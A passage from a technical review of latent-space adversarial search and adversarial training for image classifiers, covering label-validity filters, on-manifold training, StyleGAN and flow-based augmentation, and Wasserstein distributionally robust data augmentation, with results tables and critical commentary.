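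A second classifier takes very little compute to run, and if it agrees with the requested class, the image probably does show that class. Judging by the transfer results, an ordinary ResNet would wrongly reject 7.3% of the confirmed MNIST images, or 26.2% of those with pixel noise. These images fool both classifiers and may well be the most valuable for training. Song and colleagues tested only confirmed images, so their results don't show how many images that don't show the requested class would get through.

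Building the second classifier into the search is riskier than applying it afterwards, because the search then optimises against both models and can find images that the second one also misclassifies. Song and colleagues included a second classifier in their search loss for SVHN, and 15.8% of the images still no longer matched their intended label.

Another group of filters checks whether an image resembles the training data. Riccio and Tonella tested two, SelfOracle and DAIV, which use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. A poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unlike the training data. SelfOracle bases its threshold on the spread of reconstruction errors on training images. In this test, it was set so that only 0.01% of normal images would raise a false alarm. DAIV uses the threshold that best separates the training data from a different dataset,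 such as images of clothing if the classifier recognizes digits.

The two filters agreed with people on 78% of images, but that average is misleading for latent search. Neither filter rejected any of the 26 images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations that people judged invalid. This makes sense because the generator and the autoencoder learn from the same data and are likely to pick up the same low-level patterns. On ImageNet, both filters passed every image from every tool, including incoherent patches of objects that people couldn't identify. Yet the filters rejected many legible images that merely looked different from the training set, such as MNIST digits on backgrounds that weren't fully black.

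A filter based on the generator's own probability density has a more severe version of the same weakness. The in-between images in the theorem of Jang and colleagues have high density under the generator, so they pass a threshold on that density. Neither kind of filter checks the label, so a perfect image of a 1 passes easily even if the search was meant to produce a 6.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses active learning to train an automatic validator, to get more from a limited number of human labels. This brings human judgement into the filter, as Riccio and Tonella also recommend, but a validator trained to judge validity would still need a separate check of the label.

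The remaining option is to search closer to home, either near the starting image or near the centre of the latent space. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested the second approach with a StyleGAN2, a GAN that first maps its random input to an intermediate code $w$. They pulled each code towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

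With $\psi = 1$ the code is unchanged, and with $\psi = 0.6$ it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. They then mixed in part of the code for a rival class until the classifier's prediction changed. Automatic checks required that the classifier be confident about the starting image and that the altered image stay similar to the starting one.

Even after those checks, people accepted only 11 of 25 MNIST images without the pull. With $\psi = 0.6$ they accepted 20 of 25. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number rose from 13 to 17, and on Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, from 23 to 24. With 25 images per setting, only the MNIST difference is large enough to take seriously, and even there the rate didn't rise steadily as the pull got stronger, with 64% accepted at $\psi = 0.8$ and 56% at 0.7. But the accepted MNIST images also became more alike, with the average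 perceptual difference between them falling by about a fifth.

Limiting the search to a small radius around the starting code also excludes genuine errors further away, and it doesn't help if the starting image was already wrong. A single radius also sets the same limit for every class, although the results for the digit 1 suggest that some classes need a much smaller radius than others.

Because failure rates differ so much by class, it makes sense for people to label a small random sample from each class first. Checking 100 images per digit would estimate each rate to within about 10 percentage points, easily enough to reveal the problem with the digit 1. Leaving out the requested 1s would reduce the proportion of wrong labels from 13.4% to 9.2% in one of the two certified-classifier searches and from 11.2% to 7.7% in the other. Where people vote on every image, the team can also correct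 wrong labels instead of discarding the images. For example, if the workers agree that a requested 6 is really a 1, the team can add it to the training set as a 1. But the classifier may already classify that image correctly, in which case it is ordinary extra data, not a hard example.

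## Adversarial training on perturbed latent codes

A latent search can run inside the training loop. Each time a training image comes up, the search looks near its latent code for the image that the current classifier finds hardest, and the classifier then trains on that image with the original label. Stutz and colleagues call this on-manifold adversarial training and write it as

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ L\big(f_w(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta)),\, y_n\big)$$

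where $z_n$ is the code of training image $n$, $y_n$ is its label and $w$ stands for the classifier's weights. This is adversarial training with the pixel search replaced by a latent one. For a 6, the search might shrink the loop until the classifier leans towards "1", and training then adjusts the weights so that this 6 scores as a 6. On the next pass the small loop may no longer cause trouble, so the search tries something else, perhaps a stronger slant. The loop discards each hard image after use, whereas other schemes keep them in the dataset.

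Stutz and colleagues train on half unaltered and half altered images. They run all 40 search steps instead of stopping at the first error, to get close to the worst image within the bound. Training on 40,000 images for 20 passes produces about 400,000 altered images. That is too many for people to check the labels, so the method depends on the generator and the bound to preserve them.

### How the gain depends on the generator

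Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and averaged the test error over five networks for each training set size. On FONTS, the dataset of letters with an exact decoder, latent training lowered the error considerably, especially with few training images. Most of that benefit remained when they replaced the exact decoder with learned ones. The gain was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. It largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and shrank on the CelebA faces, where most of the images the search found were unrealistic.

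Random changes to the code did not help, so the search matters. Keeping the labels valid matters at least as much. When they trained one generative model on all classes together, instead of one per class, they cut the bound from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep images from changing class. Too many still did, and accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

They also tried the same training without a generator, searching instead over six numbers that control how the image is shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. On FONTS, these are exactly the changes the true decoder allows. Training this way recovered the gain on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and worked better than choosing the six numbers at random. A team that already knows which changes leave the label alone may not need a generative model.

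The results for small training sets probably overstate the benefit of learned generators. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, replicated the setup on Fashion-MNIST and describe a generative model trained on the full dataset, even when the classifier is trained on only part of it. Training a separate model for each class also requires labels for all those images. A team with only 250 labelled images could not build such a generator, so it should expect a smaller gain.

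### Photographs that lie exactly on the manifold

FONTS has an exact decoder but contains only simple letters. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, wanted photographs with the same property. They selected 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ten broad ImageNet categories and trained a StyleGAN on the training images. For every photograph $x_i$ they then looked for the intermediate code that best reproduces it:

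$$w_i = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathrm{LPIPS}(g(w), x_i) + \|g(w) - x_i\|_1$$

Here $g$ is the part of StyleGAN that turns an intermediate code into an image, and LPIPS measures how different two images look to people. The reconstructions $g(w_i)$ form a dataset called On-Manifold ImageNet. Each image has a known code and lies exactly on the generator's manifold, because the generator made it. Using these reconstructions in place of the original photographs removes inversion error from the experiment.

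They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on these images, with a bound of 4/255 per pixel for pixel attacks and 0.02 per entry for latent attacks. Their combined method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), runs both searches at every step and adds the two losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta), y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)), y_i\big) \Big\}$$

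The table shows accuracy on the test images, first unaltered and then under attacks of 50 steps.

| Training | Unaltered (%) | Pixel attack (%) | Latent attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attack, 5 steps | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent attack, 1 step | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
| Latent attack, 5 steps | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Both, 5 steps each (DMAT) | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

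A classifier given one-step latent training classified about 435 more of the 7,200 test images correctly than one trained ordinarily, but only about two correctly under the pixel attack. Pixel training lowered accuracy on unaltered images and made the classifier much more resistant to pixel changes. DMAT kept about half of the accuracy gain from latent training and nearly all of the robustness from pixel training, but it requires two searches per training step.

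An argument by Stutz and colleagues helps explain why latent training does so little against pixel attacks. Suppose that training has made the expected loss $\ell(x)$ roughly constant along the manifold around an image $x$. For any nearby image $x'$ on the manifold,

$$0 = \ell(x') - \ell(x) \approx \nabla \ell(x)^\top (x' - x)$$

so the gradient is at right angles to every direction that stays on the manifold. Whatever gradient remains points off it, and a pixel attack follows the gradient. Latent training flattens the loss along the manifold but never shows the classifier an image that lies off it. Ordinary adversarial training has the reverse gap, according to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), which describes it as concentrating on off-manifold directions and ignoring the others.

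Lin, Lau and colleagues also tested the classifiers against attacks that were not used to train any of them. Some add fog or snow, others warp the image or exploit JPEG compression, and one perturbs pixels within an $\ell_2$ limit. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Pixel training (%) | Latent training, 5 steps (%) | DMAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76 | 22.39 | 31.78 |
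| Snow | 46.39 | 28.38 | 51.19 |
| Elastic warping | 50.32 | 48.74 | 56.09 |
| JPEG | 10.23 | 0.49 | 14.31 |
| $\ell_2$ | 41.98 | 5.92 | 51.36 |

DMAT did best on all five. Latent training alone beat pixel training only on fog, which changes the whole scene smoothly, as a generator might. It did very poorly on the JPEG attack and gave almost no protection against the $\ell_2$ attack, which makes DMAT's improvement of more than 9 points on $\ell_2$ harder to explain.

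When the classifiers were tested on the original photographs instead of the reconstructions, accuracy fell from 74.72% to 67.21% with ordinary training, but only to 79.15% with one-step latent training. DMAT scored 74.72% and kept its advantage over pixel training on fog, at 36.25% against 23.28%. These figures are encouraging, but every classifier in the comparison had trained on reconstructions. The drop under ordinary training comes partly from how the dataset was built, and a team that has the original photographs would train on them. The 12-point lead of latent training is therefore better evidence that it copes with a shift between two versions of the same photographs than that it beats ordinary training on real ones.

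### Training on pairs of codes

Jalal and colleagues use their search for pairs of similar images with different classifier outputs in a training objective they call the Robust Manifold Defense:

$$\min_\theta\ \mu \max_{z,z'} L\big(C_\theta(G(z)), C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, C_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The maximum is over pairs whose images are close together, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term uses no labels and trains the classifier to give similar outputs for similar images. The second term trains it to give the correct outputs.

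Training on MNIST used the pairs much more sparingly than the formula suggests. It started from a network that had already had 200 passes of pixel-based adversarial training. Each round then found 50 pairs, took a single gradient step on them with a weight of 0.01, and ran five more passes of pixel training. About ten rounds, with about 500 pairs in total, produced the robust accuracy of 96.26% against pixel changes of total length 1.5.

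Their explanation is that pixel training had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but stalled at about 90% on test images. The pairs don't come from any training image, so a step on them may move the weights out of a poor solution, and further pixel training then finds a better one. If so, the pairs help more by shifting the weights in a useful direction than by adding training data. A control that took random steps of the same size would show whether the choice of pairs matters.

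Surprisingly, when the attack radius (the permitted change) grew from 1.5 to 2.5, the new network's accuracy fell by only about one point, to 95.21%. The network with pixel training alone fell from 89.93% to 76.09%, and one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, fell from 91.88% to 69.59%. The new network may be that robust, but all of these figures come from projected gradient descent, which can fail when a network's gradients are uninformative. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check.

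Jalal and colleagues warn against using many more pairs, because the classifier can overfit to artefacts of the generator and end up guessing at random on real digits. They tried three, five and eight passes of pixel training between batches of pairs, and five worked best.

On CelebA, training reduced the proportion of valid pairs that received different predictions from 57% to 22%. The average divergence between the two outputs fell from 2.47 to 0.08. Much of this drop occurred because the classifier became appropriately less confident about borderline faces.

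### Changing only the parts of the code that don't affect the label

A small search radius protects labels but rules out large harmless changes, such as different lighting. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, divide the code into a part $z_\parallel$ that may affect the label and a part $z_\perp$ that should not. Their method, AdvMix, keeps the first part and searches for the worst replacement for the second:

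$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

StyleGAN allows this division because it feeds the code into the image at several resolutions. The coarse layers control features such as pose, and the fine ones mostly control colour. Gowal and colleagues treat the fine layers as irrelevant to the label. Their search starts from a random fine style, improves it with gradient steps inside a small neighbourhood, and repeats this for up to five random draws. Because each start is random, the new style can be very different from the original. Treating the fine layers as irrelevant seems safe for a smile detector, but would fail for a hair colour classifier.

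The researchers tested the idea on Color-MNIST, where the colour of a training digit depends on its label and the colour of a test digit is random. A classifier that learns "red means 0" does well in training and badly in the test. In the hardest version, the digits were red, green or blue, the classifier was linear, and they trained StyleGAN mostly on red digits. The table compares AdvMix with drawing fine styles at random.

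| StyleGAN's training digits | Random styles (%) | AdvMix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55 | 85.07 |
| 99% red | 83.18 | 85.02 |
| 99.9% red | 53.56 | 85.00 |

With balanced colours, random draws already cover every case and do better than AdvMix. Gowal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is less stable. When 99.9% of the digits are red, a random draw is green or blue only about once in a thousand, so the classifier gets very little training on those colours. Five draws per digit would raise the chance of getting one of them only to about one in two hundred, so the gradient steps probably account for much of AdvMix's advantage. This suggests that searching is worthwhile when the difficult variations are rare in the generator's output.

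On CelebA they trained classifiers for four facial attributes, and AdvMix was the most accurate on each, gaining between 1.1 and 2.1 points over ordinary training. For smiling, it raised accuracy from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removes 21% of the errors, while random mixing reached only 90.36%. Pixel training usually lowered accuracy, although at the smaller of two bounds it raised accuracy for smiling to 91.11%.

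### Changing StyleGAN layer by layer

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, raise two objections to AdvMix: finding a code for every training image takes too much computation on a large dataset, and coarse changes often leave the label unchanged too. They draw new codes instead of inverting real images, and change both coarse and fine layers. They also change StyleGAN's noise inputs, which control small random details such as the exact placement of hairs. They alter a few neighbouring layers at a time to increase variety. They exclude an image from training if the search needs more than ten steps to fool the classifier, because long searches tend to give unrealistic images.

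The labels seem accurate. The majority vote among human raters matched the intended class for 98.7% of 2,400 images with altered styles and 99.7% of 2,400 with altered noise. The comparable figures for Song and colleagues' GAN search were between 84% and 91%.

The gains on ordinary test images are consistent but small. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on ten types of scene and from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces. A classifier of cars and cats improved from 94.2% to 94.7% on images from the same source as its training data and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs, which it had not trained on. Gains this small could come partly from chance variation between training runs, though accuracy reassuringly rose in all four comparisons. Similar training improved image segmentation and object detection by 1.2 points each.

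The scene classifier averaged 42.1% accuracy against attacks it had not trained on, compared with 36.5% for the best competing defence, perceptual adversarial training. But the two averages cover different attacks, and the competitor's includes the StyleGAN attack, which the scene classifier had trained on. On the three attacks that neither had trained on, the scene classifier averaged about 46.5% and the competitor about 43.0%. The new method has a larger advantage on unaltered images, where it keeps its accuracy while the competitor scores only 72.4%.

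Its accuracy of 39.4% under a pixel attack is hard to reconcile with the On-Manifold ImageNet results, where latent training left almost no accuracy under such an attack. The noise inputs may explain some of the difference. They change fine detail throughout the image, so perturbing them during training could be more like training on pixel changes than perturbing an intermediate code is. The two pixel attacks may also differ in strength.

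### Why training on an earlier search's images lowered accuracy

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on the images from the AC-GAN search of Song and colleagues. This defended against that search, raising accuracy on its images from about 15% to about 85%, but accuracy on ordinary test images fell on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on AC-GAN search results (%) |
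|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| SVHN | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| CelebA | 98.0 | 96.9 |

On MNIST, the error rate rose from 0.5% to 1.8%. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that the search spoils the images by requiring the target classifier to disagree with the auxiliary classifier, which is supposed to preserve the label. They also plotted a separate network's features for face images. The features of real faces and their own StyleGAN images overlapped, while those of the AC-GAN images were more separate.

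That explanation doesn't fit MNIST very well. Song and colleagues gave the auxiliary classifier no weight in their MNIST attacks, so if Poursaeed and colleagues used the published settings, the search didn't require a disagreement. Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Human voters had rejected the intended label of roughly one in seven digits from such searches, and training on those images teaches the classifier wrong answers. Stutz and colleagues saw the same thing when their generator mixed the classes. Poor image quality may well have added to the damage, especially on CelebA. Training only on images whose labels people had confirmed would separate the two causes.

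### Generators that invert exactly

Yüksel and colleagues blame a different weakness, inexact inversion. If the code of a photograph decodes into a blurred version of it, the classifier trains on blurred images even before the search changes anything. They use normalizing flows, generative models built from steps that can each be undone exactly. A typical step splits its input into two parts, leaves $x_1$ alone, and rescales and shifts $x_2$ by amounts computed from $x_1$:

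$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot \exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s$ and $t$ can be any neural networks. To undo the step, one computes $s$ and $t$ from $y_1$, subtracts the shift and reverses the scaling. Many such steps, with the entries mixed in between, turn an image $x$ into a code $F(x)$, and running them backwards returns exactly the same image. The flow can also calculate the probability density of an image,

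$$p(x) = p_Z(F(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

where $p_Z$ is the density of the codes and the determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Training maximises this density over the real images.

The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using either all 50,000 training images or 5% of them. The latent search took three gradient steps per image within an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.

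| Training on CIFAR-10 | 5% of the data (%) | All data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with flips and rotations | 64.1 | 95.2 |
| VAE-GAN method of Stutz and colleagues | 58.9 | 94.2 |
| Cutout (hides a random square) | 66.8 | 96.0 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and labels) | 73.4 | 95.9 |
| Flow, random changes to the code | 70.1 | 96.3 |
| Flow, latent search | 80.4 | 96.6 |

With 2,500 images, the latent search raised accuracy by 16 points over ordinary training and 7 over the best conventional augmentation. With all the data, it beat random changes to the latent code by only 0.3 points. The VAE-GAN method lowered accuracy in both cases, but Yüksel and colleagues used its default settings for CelebA, so better tuning might have helped.

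The comparison doesn't prove that exact inversion made the difference, because the flow may simply model the images better. Yüksel and colleagues list separating the two effects as future work. They also trained a classifier on 5% of the SVHN house numbers. Ordinary training reached 81.2% accuracy, and latent search with a flow trained on house numbers raised this to 86.9%, but a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, raised it to 90.5%. If the benefit came only from staying on the manifold of house numbers, the first flow should have done better, so the usual account of the manifold looks incomplete. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 also improved a classifier trained on 10% of CIFAR-100, from 36.4% to 45.0%.

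A flow's code has as many entries as the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and every possible image has a code, even static. A flow therefore doesn't confine the search to a low-dimensional surface, as a GAN with a short code does, but it makes some directions easier to move in than others. The random changes were about 10 long in latent space and the searched ones at most 1, yet both changed the pixels by similar amounts on average (4.2 and 4.6). The search had apparently found directions in which a short step in the code changes the image a lot. The resulting images still resembled the training data far more closely than pixel-attacked ones did, with an FID of 3.65 against 23.61.

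### A test with Stable Diffusion

Stutz and colleagues expected the benefit to grow as generators improved. Diffusion models are better generators, but a search with one takes about a minute, so the 400,000 searches in Stutz and colleagues' largest training runs would take one graphics card about nine months.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, avoid this by searching once, against a finished classifier, and then fine-tuning it on the results. Their classifiers decide whether an image is real or AI-generated. They held the prompt fixed and adjusted Stable Diffusion's starting noise, for up to 100 steps, until the classifier labelled the image as real. They collected six such images for each of 1,000 prompts, or 6,000 in total. Unlike in digit recognition, the correct label is never in doubt, because every image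 from the search is AI-generated, however distorted it looks.

The detectors were trained only on real photographs and images from one version of Stable Diffusion, then tested on eight generators. A detector built on CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, improved from 79.20% to 94.63% on average, and from 57.53% to 97.34% on images from BigGAN, a very different kind of generator. More of the new detector's weights were fine-tuned than the baseline's, through small added matrices (a technique called LoRA), so the fairer comparison is with the same detector fine-tuned on pixel-attacked images. That version averaged only 82% to 83%, which leaves the latent search an advantage of about 11 points.

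Retraining only the classifier's last layer gave 84.07%, and retraining the whole network gave 84.98%. A ResNet-50 detector improved by only 4 points on average, and its accuracy on the original Stable Diffusion images fell from 99.30% to 84.11%. On Chameleon, a collection of AI images from the internet, the best detector recognised only 34% of the fakes. So the gain is large on images from known generators under controlled conditions, but much less certain elsewhere.

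It is also unclear how far the result carries over to object classifiers, where labels can change and the generator's fingerprints are a nuisance rather than what the classifier should detect. Other recent work uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training without searching their latents. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier's internal features to match those of a diffusion model and reports consistent improvements beyond those from synthetic images.

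### Whether robustness on the manifold is generalization

Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold errors as ordinary mistakes, so they claim that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially the same as generalization, the ability to classify new images correctly. As they added training images, test error and the latent attack's success rate fell together. This relationship was strong on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, and it also appeared with other network designs.

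The two quantities still measure different things. Test error is an average over images, while an attack looks for the worst image in a neighbourhood. Suppose each test image has 1,000 plausible neighbours and a classifier gets exactly one of them wrong. Its average error on these neighbours is 0.1%, but a perfect search would find a misclassified neighbour for every test image.

In experiments with On-Manifold ImageNet, greater robustness to latent attacks sometimes came with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Five-step latent training gave more robustness than one-step training (27.53% against 20.19%) but lower accuracy (78.10% against 80.77%). Pixel training also improved robustness to latent attacks and lowered accuracy, compared with ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Yüksel and colleagues better fit the claim that the two improve together.

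| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images (%) | Latent attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | about 85 | 36.2 |
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 58.8 |
| Flow, random changes | 96.3 | 71.2 |
| Flow, latent search | 96.6 | 76.4 |

Zhou and colleagues found the same ordering in three of their detectors, where the latent attack succeeded 75% of the time on the least accurate, 57% on the next and 25% on the most accurate. The results suggest that accuracy and resistance to latent attacks are strongly associated but not the same. Training against a stronger latent attack can reduce accuracy, so a team that wants accuracy should choose the attack's strength based on accuracy on held-out images rather than resistance to the attack.

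Stutz and colleagues found that robustness to pixel attacks hardly changed as more training data reduced the test error, except in networks trained on pixel attacks. Those networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training, possibly because they also have to learn about noise patterns that never occur in real images. Training on pixel attacks improved latent robustness on On-Manifold ImageNet but reduced it on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on On-Manifold ImageNet but by about 10 on CIFAR-10, a loss that could outweigh any protection the training gave.

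## Appending adversarial examples at each training round

Volpi and colleagues add their hard images to the training set and keep them there until training ends, whereas latent adversarial training discards each hard image after one update. Their search changes pixels rather than latent codes. They derive the search from a mathematical definition of the domain near the source on which a classifier would perform worst.

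### The worst distribution near the source

Let $P_0$ be the source distribution, for example MNIST digits with their labels. Volpi and colleagues look for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on every distribution $P$ near it:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P:\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

The inner part finds the distribution with the highest average loss within a distance $\rho$ of the source, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Problems of this form are studied in the field of distributionally robust optimisation.

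The distance $D_\theta$ is a Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability from image to image. Moving from a labelled image $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ costs

$$c_\theta = \tfrac12\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2 + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

where $g(x)$ is the output of the classifier's last hidden layer. The infinite term forbids any move that changes the label. If every image moves one unit in feature space, the average cost is 0.5. Moving a quarter of the images by two units and leaving the rest alone also costs 0.5. The limit therefore applies to the average, whereas the pixel bound in projected gradient descent applies to each image separately.

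Volpi and colleagues adapted this approach from earlier work on small pixel changes. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, explain that measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence suit cases where both distributions contain the same possible images. A worst case defined that way could make unusual 6s more common, but producing a coloured 6 from grey ones requires a measure that allows new images, such as the Wasserstein distance.

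Sinha and colleagues wanted to resist changes too small to see, so they measured the distance in pixels. Volpi and colleagues measured it in features to allow larger changes, such as added colour.

Measuring distance in feature space permits large pixel changes but doesn't encourage them. The loss depends on an image only through its features, so a change of colour that leaves the features alone incurs no distance penalty but doesn't raise the loss either. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, argue that the distance constraint keeps the new images too close to the source, and they add a term that pushes the images away from it.

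### From distributions to single images

Nobody can search over all distributions directly, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit $\rho$ with a penalty $\gamma$ on the distance:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_P\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;(x,y))] - \gamma D_\theta(P,P_0)\big\}$$

With a fixed limit, the images share one budget. With a penalty, each image pays for its own move, so the problem splits into a separate search for each one. The result of that search is the robust surrogate loss:

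$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0)) = \sup_x\ \Big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0)) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|_2^2\Big\}$$

The average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the source equals the inner maximum of the penalty problem exactly. Sinha and colleagues also give the link back to the original limit:

$$\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]\big\}$$

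Any single penalty therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case. If the average surrogate loss is 0.3 at $\gamma = 2$, the average loss on any distribution within $\rho = 0.1$ is at most $0.3 + 2\times0.1 = 0.5$. The bound is valid only if the search for each $\phi_\gamma$ finds the true maximum.

*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats the worst case as a map that sends each source image to its own worst version. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to act as that map, whereas Volpi and colleagues search for each image's worst version separately.

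To lower the surrogate, Volpi and colleagues find the worst image $x^*$ and take the ordinary loss gradient there, $\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;(x^*,y_0))$. This is correct when the distance uses pixels. When it uses features, the distance $c_\theta$ depends on the hidden layers' weights, so the full gradient has another term, $-\gamma\nabla_\theta c_\theta$. Leaving this term out amounts to treating the distance as fixed during each update. The ordinary loss gradient is still exact for the final layer's weights, which don't affect the features.

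The training data are also only a sample from $P_0$. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Wasserstein training still overfits because it ignores this sampling error, and adds a separate allowance for it.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with $n$ labelled images and a set of initial weights, and then proceeds as follows.

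1. Train for $T_{\min}$ steps. Each step draws images at random from the dataset and lowers their ordinary loss.
2. Draw $n$ images $X_i$ with labels $Y_i$ from the dataset, and copy each one.
3. Change the pixels of each copy $x$ by $T_{\max}$ steps of gradient ascent, with the weights fixed:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\Big\{\ell(\theta;(x,Y_i)) - \frac\gamma2\|g(x)-g(X_i)\|_2^2\Big\}$$

4. Append each altered image to the dataset with its old label $Y_i$.
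5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for $K$ rounds.
6. Train for $T$ more steps on the whole enlarged dataset.

The copy starts out identical to $X_i$, so the penalty's gradient is zero and only the loss determines the first ascent step. From the second step on, the penalty pulls the features back towards those of $X_i$. The algorithm holds $Y_i$ fixed, so the infinite penalty for changing the label never applies and doesn't prevent a 6 from turning into a 0 and entering the dataset labelled "6".

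For digits, Volpi and colleagues used $n = 10{,}000$. They enlarged the MNIST images to 32 by 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels so the search could add colour. Each round had 100 training steps on 32 images each, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the weights, followed by 15 ascent steps with $\eta = 1$. They also tested the method on computer-generated street scenes, where a network labels every pixel, using 900 images, 500 training steps on 8 images each, and 50 ascent steps with $\eta = 2$.

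With these settings, the digit searches happen very early. The first search comes after 100 steps with batches of 32, which draw 3,200 images, less than a third of the dataset. All three rounds of search are over after 300 steps. Qiao and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps in their digit experiments. If training here takes about as long, 97% of it uses hard images made for a much earlier version of the classifier.

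A reviewer of Volpi and colleagues' NeurIPS paper doubted that feature distances would be informative early in training. The features of a barely trained network may not separate a digit's shape from its colour. This is less of a problem in the street-scene settings, where the network trains on 4,000 draws from a set of 900 images before the first search.

### Why the examples stay in the dataset

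Sinha and colleagues run a new search for every training image at every step and use each result once. Their training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Appending the images to the training set for reuse avoids many of these searches. Three rounds on 10,000 digits need 30,000 searches of 15 steps each, or 450,000 gradient calculations. Running a new 15-step search for every image drawn during 10,000 training steps would need 4.8 million.

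Keeping images from earlier rounds probably also helps the classifier retain what it has learned. Suppose the first round produces 6s with pale strokes and the second 6s with noisy backgrounds. If the dataset contained only the latest images, the classifier could lose its ability to read pale strokes while learning to handle the noise.

The drawback of appending examples is that the training set no longer matches the theory. Minimising the surrogate loss would require training on the worst images for the current weights, but the dataset mixes original images with the worst ones for several older sets of weights. Volpi and colleagues therefore call the procedure a heuristic.

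After $K$ rounds, the dataset contains $(K+1)n$ images. The algorithm in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead adds an altered copy of every image in the enlarged dataset at each round, so the dataset doubles each time and reaches $2^K n$ images.

| Rounds | $n$ images added per round | Whole dataset altered |
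|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 320,000 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 10,240,000 |

The algorithm doubles the dataset each round, but the text of the paper by Zhao, Liu and colleagues mentions $N$ new images per round, where $N$ is the size of the original dataset, so their experiments may not have doubled the data every time. After three rounds, the original images make up an eighth of the dataset with doubling and a quarter with $N$ new images per round.

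Volpi and colleagues also describe their starting images in two ways. In their equation, each search starts from the version of the image made in the previous round, so an image added in round three has gone through three searches. In their algorithm, the starting images are drawn at random from the whole dataset, so an image added in round three has gone through about 1.8 searches on average. In both cases, the penalty measures distance from the current round's starting image rather than from the original, so changes can accumulate over several rounds.

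### The added example as a Newton step

The first of the paper's two theorems gives an approximate formula for the features of an added image. Write $v$ for a feature vector and $v_0 = g(x_0)$ for the features of the original. Near $v_0$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(v_0+\delta) \approx \ell(v_0) + \nabla\ell^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

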